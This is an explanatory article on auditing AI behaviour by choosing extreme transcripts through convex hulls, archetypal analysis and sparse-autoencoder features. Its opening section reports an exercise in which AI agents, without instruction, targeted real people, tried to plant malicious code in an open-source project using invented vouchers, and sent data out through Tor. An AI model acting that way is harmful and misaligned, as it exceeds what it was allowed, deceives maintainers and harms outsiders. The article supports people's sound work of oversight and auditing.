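# Choosing extreme, interpretable cases to audit an AI model's behaviour

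## The auditor's problem: many recorded cases, time to read few

Extreme-case selection is a way to choose which of an AI model's recorded outputs to read when there is no time to read them all. The auditor turns each output into a list of numbers, treats those numbers as coordinates, and picks real outputs that lie at the outer corners of the cloud of points. The underlying statistics come from air-pollution research in the early 1990s.

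An audit checks what a system does against a standard, such as a law, a company policy or a published specification. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) follow an IEEE software standard in defining an audit as an independent evaluation of conformance to rules, plans and procedures. Internal auditors work for the developer and can examine training data and unfinished versions of the model, while external auditors often see only the model's outputs. A red-team exercise is narrower and more hostile, with people or other models deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. Raji and colleagues compare algorithmic audits to bug bounties, where a company pays outside hackers for the security flaws they find, and the comparison fits red-teaming at least as well.

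Both activities leave a log. A case is one unit of behaviour in that log: a single response, a whole conversation, or an agent's run. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The pool is all the cases the auditor can choose from, and it grows quickly because running a model again costs little. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a cybersecurity study in which nine models tried 71 tasks ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading a 10,000-word transcript takes forty minutes, and reading a thousand of them takes about seventeen working weeks.

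### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, agents in ten of the runs targeted real people and organisations without being told to. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

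NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* (2026), a security vendor's summary, puts the 122 runs at more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 a run. Suppose an auditor has time for twelve runs and draws them at random. The chance of missing all ten bad ones is the number of ways to draw twelve from the other 112, divided by the number of ways to draw twelve from the whole pool:

$$\frac{\binom{112}{12}}{\binom{122}{12}} \approx 0.34$$

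So about one time in three, this auditor reads a tenth of the pool and reports nothing. To push that chance below 5%, the auditor would have to draw 31 runs, a quarter of the pool. The chance of missing a particular case is higher. Only one GPT-5.6 Sol run had an unsanctioned action, and an auditor who draws twelve runs at random will miss it nine times in ten.

After AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, staff reviewed every run using automated scanning and expert reading. Where there is enough money and staff, reviewing every run is better than any selection, but it can still miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, searched old agent logs for cheating on tests with an automated review tool and had people check every instance it reported, yet it warns that false negatives are possible. Checking the reported instances removes false alarms, but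 it can't recover cases the tool missed.

This arithmetic doesn't show that selecting extreme runs would have caught the ten runs. That depends on the numbers the auditor uses to describe a run. A run full of messages to outsiders is extreme if one of those numbers counts such messages, but may look average if none does. However, AISI says that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, so a reader needed only an example or two of each behaviour to learn what had happened.

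### Two aims for a small selection

A small selection of cases can aim for either of two kinds of coverage. Support coverage is how much of the pool's range of behaviour the selection spans, however rare each part of that range is. (In probability theory, the support of a distribution is roughly the set of values that can occur.) Density coverage is how well the selection represents what is common in the pool. A selection of twelve cases can do very well on one and badly on the other.

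Whether an auditor needs the support or the density depends on the question. Support, meaning which behaviours occur at all, matters for "Does the agent ever contact strangers?", "What kinds of failure does this release have?" and "Where should we write new tests?" A behaviour that turns up once in 5,000 conversations counts as much here as one that turns up daily. Density, meaning how often each behaviour occurs, matters for "What share of refusals was unjustified?", "Did the new version get ruder?" and "What will a typical user encounter on a typical day?"

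Extreme cases and random samples can't replace each other. If four of twelve extreme cases involve deception, the auditor still doesn't know how often the model deceives, because the cases were chosen for being extreme. A random sample does give a rate, with a margin of error. But the absence of a behaviour from a random sample of twelve is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, since a sample of that size from AISI's pool would have missed the behaviour a third of the time. An auditor who wants to know both how often a behaviour occurs and what its extreme cases look like probably needs two selections, and should report them separately.

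### Corners and mixtures

To span a range of responses, the auditor needs to define its corners. Suppose each response gets two scores from 0 to 10, one for how much it flatters the user and one for how much it hedges. Response A does neither and scores (0, 0). Response B only flatters and scores (10, 0), and response C only hedges and scores (0, 10). Plotted on a graph, the three responses form the corners of a triangle.

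A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. Half of A, 30% of B and 20% of C gives 0.5 × (0, 0) + 0.3 × (10, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 10) = (3, 2), a point inside the triangle. Every point of the triangle, edges included, comes from some such choice of weights, and no point outside it does. For any number of cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any number of scores, a convex combination is

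$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

and the set of all of them is the convex hull of the pool. With two scores it is the shape that a rubber band makes when it snaps tight around pins at the data points.

A fourth response, D, both flatters and hedges heavily, scoring (6, 6). Matching those scores with a mixture of the first three responses would take 60% of B, 60% of C and minus 20% of A. Negative weights aren't allowed, so D lies outside the triangle and becomes a fourth corner of the hull. These corners are the hull vertices, the cases whose scores no mixture of the other cases can reproduce. A response at (5, 0) is on the boundary but is not a vertex, because half of A and half of B gives the same scores.

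A response is a "mixture" here only in its scores. The hull guarantees that the measured scores of a response at (3, 2) lie between those of the corners, but the response does not join passages from A and B, and it may read like neither. An auditor with only an afternoon can still read A, B, C and D and know how far the pool extends on the two things measured.

Cluster analysis, the more familiar way to summarise a pool, picks out quite different points. *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis* (Keller, Samarin and colleagues, 2020) compares two methods on a classic set of iris flower measurements. K-means, a clustering method, sorts points into groups and represents each group by its average. Archetypal analysis looks for a few extreme profiles whose mixtures approximate all the data. For the species *Iris virginica*, the k-means average had a sepal (one of the leaf-like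 outer parts of the flower) 6.8 cm long and 3.1 cm wide, while the archetype's sepal was 7.8 cm long and 3.0 cm wide.

Both answers are valid. The 6.8 cm flower shows what a virginica usually looks like, while the 7.8 cm flower is an extreme that shows which way the species departs from the others and about how far. Keller and colleagues themselves think clustering is the more natural choice when the data fall into groups. Both flowers are computed profiles that may not match any real flower. An auditor wants real cases to read, so the versions that select them, medoids for clusters and archetypoids for archetypes, matter more in practice.

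In archetypal analysis, an archetype is a point in a space of scores, an extreme profile computed as a convex combination of real cases. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to a Greek noun for an original pattern and mentions both Plato's pure forms and Carl Jung's images of a collective nature, but none of these meanings apply to the method. An archetype is not a personality type, and finding one with high scores for flattery doesn't show that the model contains a flattering persona.

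### Smog, face masks and cockpits

An auditor with many transcripts and time to read only a few has to choose which ones to read. Cutler and Breiman (1994) report in *Archetypal Analysis* that the same kind of problem gave them the idea of archetypes. The US Environmental Protection Agency had paid for computer models of how ozone forms in the lower atmosphere. These models contained hundreds of chemical equations and took about a day to simulate one day, so a project could simulate only a few days, and someone had to choose which.

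Their paper works through a small example, fitting three archetypes to nine daily measurements from 330 days of 1976 in the Los Angeles Basin. One archetype is plainly a hot summer day, with ozone at the 92nd percentile and poor visibility. Another looks like a cooler day towards winter, and the third is harder to name. Cutler and Breiman then described each day only by its mixture weights (its shares of the three archetypes) and tried to predict the original measurements from those. The weights accounted for 85% of the variance in ozone and 93% in the temperature of the inversion layer (the lid of warm air that traps smog), but only 45% in wind speed and 37% in visibility. Twelve extreme transcripts will likewise capture some aspects of a model's behaviour well and others badly, and an auditor will have to check each aspect separately to find out which.

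Cutler and Breiman also explain why taking the strangest cases isn't enough. An earlier proposal was to pick the points furthest from the average, using a distance that allows for correlated variables. They object that these points may be very similar to one another. In an audit, this could mean reading a dozen transcripts of the same oddity. Archetypes are useful because together they have to approximate all the other cases, which makes them extreme in different directions.

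Another example in the paper uses six head measurements of 200 Swiss soldiers, which the Swiss Army wanted for designing face masks. Cutler and Breiman designed no masks, and say they included the heads for their intuitive appeal. Later authors sometimes overstate the example, as Corsaro and Marino do in *Archetypal Analysis of Interval Data* when they list mask design among the method's early applications. The example does show a weakness of principal components, the standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data, which produced some "heads" with a negative distance between two points on the face. Archetypes can't have this problem, because each is a mixture of real heads.

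Ergonomics moved from describing extremes to testing with them. Designers check a product against a few "boundary cases", body shapes at the edge of what the product must fit. *Accommodation levels for ellipsoid versus cuboid defined boundary cases* (2015) describes this as a common approach and rates cases based on a single body measurement as poor for most design problems. *Anthropometric accommodation percentage comparison for univariate and multivariate representative Mexican hand models* separates boundary approaches from distributed ones, a distinction similar to the one between support and density. Epifanio, Vinué and Alemany, in *Archetypal analysis*, explain when designers use each. Clothing comes in many sizes, so the test bodies should be spread across the distribution. A helicopter cockpit comes in one size and must fit everyone, so the test bodies should lie on the boundary.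 A rule that a model must never break likewise has to hold in every case, so its test cases should also lie on the boundary.

Epifanio and colleagues analysed six body measurements used in cockpit design, taken from 2,420 US Air Force personnel in 1967, and settled on seven archetypes. Some are obvious, such as the man who is large in everything and the man who is small in everything. Another is fairly large overall but has short arms, with his reach at the 10th percentile and his other measurements between the 66th and the 87th. None of these values is extreme on its own, so a designer who looked up only the largest and smallest value of each measurement would miss him. The usual method, based on principal components, missed him too. Similarly, a transcript can have ordinary individual scores but a rare combination of them.

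The cockpit precedent applies less well to AI for two reasons. First, the ergonomic argument is that a cockpit that fits the seven archetypes also fits the bodies in between, which Epifanio and colleagues say assumes that the seat and rudder adjust in small enough steps. An AI model has no comparable adjustment, so good behaviour in the extreme cases does not imply good behaviour between them, and passing a set of extreme tests is weaker evidence than it would be for a cockpit. Second, Epifanio and colleagues discarded the most extreme 5% of bodies before they began, because they only meant to accommodate 95% of the population. An auditor usually can't risk that. In AISI's pool, a 5% trim would remove six runs, and if the scores worked well, the runs with unsanctioned actions would be among the first removed.

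## Turning model behaviour into numbers

The cockpit designers started with body measurements in centimetres, but an auditor starts with transcripts and has to decide how to measure them. The auditor chooses what counts as one case, what to record about it, on what scale, and how many numbers to keep. These choices determine which cases can turn out to be extreme. The resulting list of numbers is the case's behaviour vector, and each number is a position on one axis of the behaviour space.

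### What counts as one case

Single responses are enough for questions about isolated acts, such as whether a model refuses harmless requests. The auditor needs whole conversations to study behaviour that builds up over several turns. If a model gives way after five rounds of pushback, its sixth response on its own looks like that of a model that simply agrees. An agent's whole run is the better unit when the harm lies in a sequence of actions, as it did when the agent in AISI's exercise invented people to vouch for its code.

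Units longer than a single message need a rule for combining many message scores into one number. If one message in a run of 1,700 goes to a stranger, the run's average on an axis for contacting strangers is about 0.0006 and its maximum is 1. The maximum is clearly better for rare acts, but it can rise and never fall as a run gets longer, so long runs tend to rank as more extreme in the pool because of their length. Recording length separately lets the auditor see when this has happened.

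### Four kinds of measurement

Judge scores are the most direct way to turn behaviour into numbers. A person or a model scores each case against a written rubric, so an extreme case is one with a very high or low score on something the auditor has already named. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) describes VibeCheck, which finds axes in the outputs themselves, such as friendly versus formal. A panel of language models then judges which of two outputs is higher on each axis and records 1 or −1, or 0 for a tie. These scores only compare the two outputs, so one can score higher than the other on every axis and still be ordinary in the pool as a whole.

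A fixed question set works much like a rubric. The auditor asks the same questions about every transcript ("Did the agent contact anyone outside the task?"), or asks the model the same questions many times and treats each set of answers as a case. An extreme case has an unusual combination of answers, which a reader can describe by listing the answers.

Text embeddings are harder to interpret. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The individual numbers have no labels. When a case is extreme in some direction, the reader has to guess from the text what that direction means, and it may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

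Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to provide named axes without a written rubric. An SAE is a small network that converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of feature values, most of them zero at any given moment. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass every text through the same "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, regardless of which model wrote it, and take each feature's highest value across the text's tokens (words or parts of words). A language model labels each feature after seeing ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't. An extreme case is a text that strongly activates some feature or combination of features, and the labels, if they are right, describe what makes it extreme.

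Features can pick up behaviour that a rubric writer might not think to look for. In the training data for Tulu-3, an open model, Jiang and colleagues found that features for maths and lists in the prompts were correlated with a "hope" feature in the responses. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tulu-3 had learned to add to its answers to multi-part problems with a character in them. It did so even for some coding questions.

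However, some features are missing. The SAE has 65,536 features but only 61,521 labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, which released the SAE, removed many harmful features. A safety audit needs those features most. The tool also took at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so an auditor would have to split a long agent run into many pieces.

The labels can be wrong too. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature first labelled as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. Tests with new prompts showed that it mainly responded to informal French. Another feature had no single meaning, and the competing explanations included code and medical research. The paper reports that a revised label beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote the labels.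 This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, one of them would win 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good. The individual examples are more convincing, and they suggest that an auditor should test a label before using it to describe an extreme case.

### When topic or length produces the extremes

An auditor who embeds a pool of transcripts and picks the extremes may get transcripts that are unusual in topic, language or length rather than in how the model behaved. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems, and ordinary embeddings grouped them by topic, such as time, money and counting objects. Embeddings that accept instructions produced much the same groups, even when told to represent the style of reasoning. The groups did reflect style when the researchers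 kept only the 500 SAE features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", with separate groups for solutions that relied on "first" and "then", solutions that relied on "so" and "since", and solutions that just calculated.

The ordinary embedding failed in a similar way on a search for "model stuck in repetitive loop", returning a text about repetitive loops. The SAE features returned a text that was itself stuck in a loop, which is the kind of result an auditor nearly always wants.

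SAE features can also reflect topic. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) argues that features are best understood as themes that combine to explain an embedding. Its SAEs take whole-document embeddings as input, while Jiang and colleagues use token-level activity, so the argument may apply less to their features. But Jiang and colleagues still had to filter by label to get reasoning style.

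If the pool has several responses to each prompt, the auditor can measure how much of the variation comes from the prompt:

$$\text{prompt share} = \frac{\sum_{p} n_p \lVert \bar{x}_p - \bar{x} \rVert^2}{\sum_{i} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of responses to prompt $p$, $\bar{x}_p$ is their average vector and $\bar{x}$ is the average of the whole pool. A share near 1 means the vectors mostly reflect what the user asked. The share is above zero even when prompts make no difference (about 0.10 for 100 prompts with ten responses each), so the auditor should compare it with the share obtained after shuffling the prompt labels.

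One way to correct for topic is to subtract each prompt's average score and select again. If the selection changes completely, topic was probably driving it. But subtraction also hides any failure that a model repeats in all ten responses to a prompt, because those responses then look average. It is therefore safer to use subtraction as a test than as the final measurement.

To check whether length affects which cases are extreme, the auditor can cut all the texts to the same number of words, embed them again and see whether the same cases are still extreme. A more direct test is to rewrite an extreme case twice, once changing only the topic and once changing only the conduct. If changing the topic moves the vector further, the axes are mostly measuring topic.

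### Features that change between training runs

Training an SAE twice can also give different features. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same SAE on the same images four times, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of different runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For a standard type called TopK, the average was around 0.5. As a first approximation, they take this to mean that half the concepts survive a rerun and half are new, but it would also fit a rerun in which every concept shifted somewhat. Two auditors who train their own SAEs on the same data could therefore end up with different axes and so different extreme cases. Using one published SAE makes the result repeatable, but the choice of that SAE is still arbitrary.

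Their remedy borrows from archetypal analysis. In a normal SAE each feature has a direction that can point anywhere. In an archetypal SAE each direction has to be a convex combination of real data points, so it stays inside their convex hull. With hundreds of millions of data points that is too much to compute, so Fel and colleagues first reduce the data to 32,000 k-means centroids and build the directions from those:

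$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $D$ are the feature directions and the rows of $C$ are the centroids. Each row of $W$ holds the weights of one convex combination, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets a direction lie slightly outside the centroids' convex hull.

On DINOv2, an image model, this raised stability from 0.542 to 0.927, while the variance explained by the SAE fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. In a test on artificial collages, where the right answer was four known objects per image, accuracy rose from 81% to 94%. Another test compared features with the directions that an image classifier uses, and the gains depended on the settings. For the ConvNeXt model with 32,000 features and the loosest correction, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.56, but with 512 features it fell to 0.12. All the experiments used image models, so the benefit for language-model transcripts is still a guess.

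Despite its name, an archetypal SAE doesn't find extreme cases, because the 32,000 centroids it builds on are averages, which are close to the opposite of extremes. Alcacer and colleagues add that the constraint limits where the directions can lie but doesn't push them outwards. Fel and colleagues tried outlier detection and approximate hulls as sources of anchors, but found centroids the most reliable. The method could give an auditor steadier axes, but the auditor would still have to select the cases.

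### A small invented pool

The methods are easier to compare on one set of data, so the examples below use an invented pool of 323 transcripts. A judge gave each transcript two scores from 0 to 10, one for refusing harmless requests and one for agreeing with false statements.

| Transcripts | Refuses harmless requests | Agrees with false statements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 6 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 6 |
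| 20 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Most of the pool falls into three large groups: mild on both counts, fairly prone to refuse, and fairly prone to agree. A, B and C are single transcripts at the corners of the hull, and all the others lie inside the triangle they form. These three are easy to name because the model refuses everything in B, agrees with everything in C, and does neither in A.

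Suppose that one of the 100 transcripts at (2, 2) also reveals another user's home address. It is the worst transcript in the pool, but it has the same scores as the other 99. No method that uses only these two scores can distinguish it from the others, because a case is extreme only relative to the axes. To find it, someone has to add an axis for privacy or happen to read the transcript.

### Shifting, turning and stretching the axes

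Scores often come on different scales, and it matters which changes of scale are harmless. Archetypal analysis chooses its $K$ extremes $a_1, \dots, a_K$ to minimise the residual sum of squares, the total squared distance between each case $x_n$ and its mixture:

$$\mathrm{RSS} = \sum_{n} \Big\lVert x_n - \sum_{k} s_{nk} a_k \Big\rVert^2, \qquad s_{nk} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k s_{nk} = 1$$

If the auditor rotates all the data by $R$, multiplies it by a nonzero number $\alpha$ and shifts it by a vector $b$, each $x$ becomes $\alpha R x + b$. The weights sum to one, so the mixture also shifts by $b$, which cancels, and each error $r$ becomes $\alpha R r$. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the squared length of the new error is $\alpha^2 \lVert r \rVert^2$. The RSS of every choice of extremes is therefore multiplied by the same $\alpha^2$, and the same choice still has the lowest RSS.

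Stretching only one axis, however, can change the ranking of the choices. If the auditor multiplies the refusal score by 10, errors in refusal count 100 times as much as before, while errors in agreement count the same. Alcacer and colleagues state the invariance for "an affine transformation", a term that normally includes stretching one axis. But they spell out the case of subtracting the mean and multiplying by a single factor, and the result doesn't extend to unequal stretching.

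Suppose the auditor wants the two real transcripts whose mixtures come closest to the whole invented pool. On the original scores, the best pair is one transcript at (6, 2) and one at (2, 6), with an RSS of 912, and neither is a corner of the hull. If someone records refusals from 0 to 100 and leaves agreement at 0 to 10, the best pair becomes B and a transcript at (2, 2), with an RSS of about 2,599. The auditor then reads two different transcripts, although the behaviour is the same.

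The hull vertices are A, B and C on both scales, because rescaling doesn't change which cases are exact mixtures of others. If a mixture reproduces a case exactly, the same weights still reproduce it after rescaling, and the same is true when the rescaling is reversed. Changing the units therefore doesn't affect the full list of vertices, but it can change which cases are chosen when their number is fixed.

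A common fix is to divide each score by its standard deviation. In the invented pool the two scores have the same spread, so this undoes the change to a 100-point scale and brings back the original pair. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes rare behaviours stand out. If only one run out of 122 has a yes on a yes/no axis, that run is 11 standard deviations from the mean. This suits an auditor looking for rare failures, provided the yes isn't a scoring error. No scale is neutral, and an auditor who thinks privacy failures matter more than rudeness can reasonably stretch the privacy axis, as long as they give the factor in the audit report.

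### Using fewer axes

Each extra axis gives a case another way to be extreme, and with enough axes almost every case is a corner. Auditors with thousands of embedding dimensions or SAE features therefore need to reduce their number. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the axes with the main directions of variation, each at right angles to the others. Keeping all the components only shifts and rotates the data, so any damage comes from dropping some of them.

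Alcacer and colleagues report that archetypal analysis after PCA gives results similar to the full method. This is good evidence that PCA preserves the main shape of the data, but weaker evidence that it preserves rare behaviour, which contributes little variance. In the invented pool, the first component is in effect the refusal score minus the agreement score, and it accounts for 75% of the variance. B and C are at its two ends, and A is in the middle with the transcripts at (2, 2) and (3, 3). A transcript at (10, 10), the worst possible on both scores, would also be in the middle.

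An extreme case found after PCA was also extreme before it, because dropping components can't create new corners. It can hide existing ones, though, so an auditor may miss some extreme cases. Choosing a dozen named axes by hand is less automatic but probably safer, because the auditor knows what was left out.

### Yes/no answers and ordered scores

Squared error is a natural measure for lengths and temperatures. Wedenborg, Hinrich and Mørup (2026), in *Efficient and Generalizable Archetypal Analysis for Discrete Data*, point out that it amounts to assuming bell-shaped noise, which fits yes/no answers, counts and categories badly. They treat the mixture's value $r$ as the probability of a yes and minimise the negative log-likelihood, which for a single answer $x$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) is

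$$-\big[x \log r + (1 - x)\log(1 - r)\big]$$

Suppose the true answer is yes. A mixture that gives yes a probability of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81, and one that gives it 0.01 has a only slightly larger squared error of 0.98. The negative log-likelihood, however, doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, so it penalises a model much more heavily for treating something that happened as almost impossible.

Probabilistic archetypal analysis produces archetypes that are lists of probabilities, which no real case can match exactly. *Probabilistic Archetypal Analysis* (2013) applies the method to a yes/no survey of 2,958 winter tourists in Austria and prints each of six archetypes next to the real tourist closest to it. Some features of the archetypes are missing from these tourists. One archetype had a fair chance of going hiking, but its nearest real tourist didn't hike. An auditor reading a real transcript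 should likewise keep the computed profile beside it. Wedenborg and colleagues see the restriction to real cases as a loss of flexibility, but an auditor wants that restriction because it provides something to read.

When the list of rare behaviours is long, two runs can also look alike merely because they share dozens of noes. Jaccard similarity avoids this by dividing the number of shared yeses by the number of questions on which at least one run has a yes. Alcacer and colleagues use it to analyse votes in the US Congress with kernel archetypal analysis, a variant that needs only the similarities between cases. Its archetypes generally don't correspond to any set of original answers, so nobody can inspect them unless the method is restricted to real cases.

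Judge scores from 1 to 5 have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may be bigger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. *Modeling Human Responses by Ordinal Archetypal Analysis* (2024) fits such answers directly and can also correct for response bias, where people use the same scale differently. On artificial data with biased answers, the correction more accurately captured how each respondent related to the archetypes, though in some conditions it overfitted and handled noisy answers badly. Correcting for a judge's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale presumably carries the same risk.

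Another variant, copula archetypal analysis, gives the same result after any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. The choice of units therefore doesn't matter, but the method can't use the size of the gap between scores. In the invented pool, B would be equally extreme with a refusal score of 7 or 10, because no other transcript scores above 6.

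## Finding the corners: hull vertices and quick approximations

The most direct way to select extreme cases is to list every hull vertex and read them all. The test for a case $x_j$ is to look for a mixture of the other cases that reproduces it:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_i x_i = x_j, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i \neq j} w_i = 1$$

If no weights satisfy these conditions, $x_j$ is a vertex. The conditions are all linear in the weights, so checking them is a linear program, a standard problem that free, reliable software can solve. The solver only has to find one set of weights that works or establish that there is none, with nothing to optimise. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the same test to decide whether a new data point lies inside the hull of a training set. For 5,000 transcripts scored on twelve axes, finding every vertex means solving 5,000 small problems, each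 with 4,999 unknown weights and 13 equations.

In the invented pool, A, B and C are the only vertices. The transcripts at (3, 3) fail the test because 0.4A + 0.3B + 0.3C gives exactly (3, 3). The large group at (2, 2) equals 0.6A + 0.2B + 0.2C, and the other two groups are weighted averages with 0.6 on B or C and 0.2 on each of the remaining corners. B passes because no other transcript scores above 6 for refusal, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. C passes for the same reason on agreement. A passes because its two scores add up to 0, while every other transcript's add up to at least 4.

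The argument for A works in general. A case is a vertex exactly when some weighted sum of the scores, with positive or negative weights, is higher for that case than for any other. Many solvers can return those weights when they find that no mixture of the other cases matches it. The weights are worth keeping because they show in what respect the case is extreme.

If a second transcript also scored (10, 0), both it and B would fail the test because they would be duplicates, so the auditor has to merge identical behaviour vectors first. The invented pool has 323 transcripts but only seven distinct vectors. The test also doesn't measure how far a case sticks out. A transcript at (5.1, 5) would lie only 0.07 outside the line from B to C and would be listed just as B is, although a judge scoring it again could easily give it a 5 instead of 5.1.

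### Quickhull

The linear program tests cases one at a time, whereas Quickhull, an algorithm whose general version dates from 1996, constructs the hull itself. On two axes, it draws a line between the leftmost and rightmost cases, finds the case furthest from that line on each side, and discards everything inside the resulting triangles. It then repeats the process on each new edge until no cases are left outside. In the invented pool, it starts with A and B, finds C, and discards the other 320 transcripts in one step.

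With $d$ axes, Quickhull starts from $d+1$ cases that don't lie on a common flat surface. Their hull is bounded by flat pieces called facets. For each facet with cases beyond it, the algorithm takes the case furthest from that facet, removes every facet that faces the case, and builds new facets from the case to the edge of the hole.

Tracking the facets takes much more computation as axes are added. The hull of 323 cases has at most 323 edges on two axes and 642 facets on three, but on ten axes it can have about 26.7 billion. Real data usually produce far fewer, but an auditor needs only the vertices, so the linear program is the safer choice beyond about eight axes.

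### When nearly every case is a corner

With yes/no rubrics, the list of vertices is usually too long to read, and a faster algorithm doesn't shorten it. Suppose some mixture reproduces a transcript's answers exactly. Where the transcript has a yes (1), the weighted average must be 1, so every case in the mixture must have a yes. Likewise, where the transcript has a no (0), every case must have a no. Every case in the mixture therefore has the same answers as the transcript, so each distinct pattern of answers is a vertex. Twenty items allow $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 patterns, so a pool of 5,000 runs could easily have thousands of vertices.

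Plotting the data won't reveal the problem. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used eight popular methods to plot all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, which are exactly these yes/no patterns, in two dimensions. None of the plots showed that every point was a corner.

A single yes/no axis among continuous ones is much less trouble and can be useful. If the auditor of the invented pool adds a third axis for leaks, scored 0 or 1, the transcript with the home address moves from (2, 2) to (2, 2, 1), and all the others score 0 on the new axis. No mixture of the other transcripts can score 1 on that axis, so the leak transcript becomes a vertex alongside A, B and C. The auditor now has four transcripts to read, including the one with the leak.

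Continuous scores give shorter lists, at least on a few axes. Mathematicians have studied this by scattering $n$ points evenly at random inside a fixed shape and counting the vertices of their hull, a line of work that Rényi and Sulanke began in the 1960s. *Expected Size of Random Tukey Layers and Convex Layers* (2020) gives their result for a polygon with $k$ corners:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of vertices}] = \tfrac{2}{3}\, k \ln n + O(1)$$

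The last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. For a triangle, the main term is about 12 for 323 points and 18 for 10,000, so a pool thirty times larger has only about seven more vertices. The extra vertices aren't very informative either. According to *On the boundary structure of the convex hull of random points* (2021), each corner of the polygon contributes two-thirds of $\ln n$ vertices, and the figure is the same if one counts only vertices arbitrarily close to the corner. The vertices bunch together near the corners, so an auditor who reads them all will read many near-copies.

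The number of hull vertices rises faster for round clouds and on more axes. *Random convex chains through the lens of analytic combinatorics* (2025) gives the growth rates for $n$ points on $d$ axes as $(\ln n)^{d-1}$ for shapes with flat sides and $n^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$ for smooth ones. For 10,000 points in a smooth shape, the rate works out to about 22 on two axes and 1,870 on ten, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the shape.

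These rates assume a fixed number of axes and a pool that keeps growing. Auditors more often have a fixed pool and a growing list of axes. Sidorov (2018), in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*, gives a bound that suits this situation, using an approach from a 1988 paper by Bárány and Füredi. Take $n$ points spread evenly through a ball. The hull of any $k$ points in the ball fills at most $k/2^d$ of its volume, because $k$ balls of half the radius are enough to cover that hull. The chance that one particular point falls inside the hull of the others is therefore at most $(n-1)/2^d$. Adding this up over all the points gives

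$$P(\text{some point is not a vertex}) \le \frac{n(n-1)}{2^d}$$

For 323 points and 21 axes, the right-hand side is 323 × 322 / 2,097,152, or just under 0.05. So if the invented pool were a random cloud with 21 continuous scores, the chance that all 323 transcripts were vertices would be more than 95%.

Transcripts don't fill a ball evenly, but real data show much the same pattern. Balestriero and colleagues passed images through a trained network and used 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers it produced for each image as axes. With a million training images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, 90% of new images lay inside the training hull on ten axes, 26% on twenty and 1% on thirty. A new image outside the hull would become a vertex if added to the pool, so on thirty axes nearly every image in the pool should be a vertex. Handwritten digits were a partial exception, with 14% still inside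 on thirty axes. Text embeddings with hundreds of axes are unlikely to have a larger share of points inside the hull.

An axis that is a weighted sum of other axes adds no vertices. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, data confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace behaved like four-dimensional data however many columns they had. But an axis with a curved relationship to another can add many vertices. If one axis is the square of another, all the cases lie on a parabola and every distinct case is a vertex, even though only one thing varies.

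The full vertex list is therefore enough when there are very few axes, the scores are continuous and the pool is small. For 5,000 cases spread evenly over a square (two axes), the main term of the formula gives about 23 vertices. Affentranger and Wieacker's version for more dimensions gives about 109 for a cube (three axes) and 316 for four axes. These figures are only rough guides for real scores, but counting the vertices takes little compute, so an auditor with a handful of axes may as well try it first.

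If the list is short, the auditor can remove the vertices and run the test again to get the next layer of the pool. In the invented pool, the second layer is the three large groups and the third is (3, 3). Looking at further layers also helps guard against scoring errors, since a single wrong score can create a false vertex that hides a real one.

### Flat projections and random directions

When the list is too long, several faster methods find a smaller number of real cases at or near the corners. Alcacer and colleagues describe one that projects the data onto two dimensions at a time, finds the hull of each projection and combines the results. An auditor with twelve axes has 66 pairs to project onto, and Quickhull is fast on each. A corner of one of these projections is also a corner of the full hull, provided no other case projects to the same point, because a weighted sum of two scores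 is also a weighted sum of all twelve, with the other ten weights set to zero.

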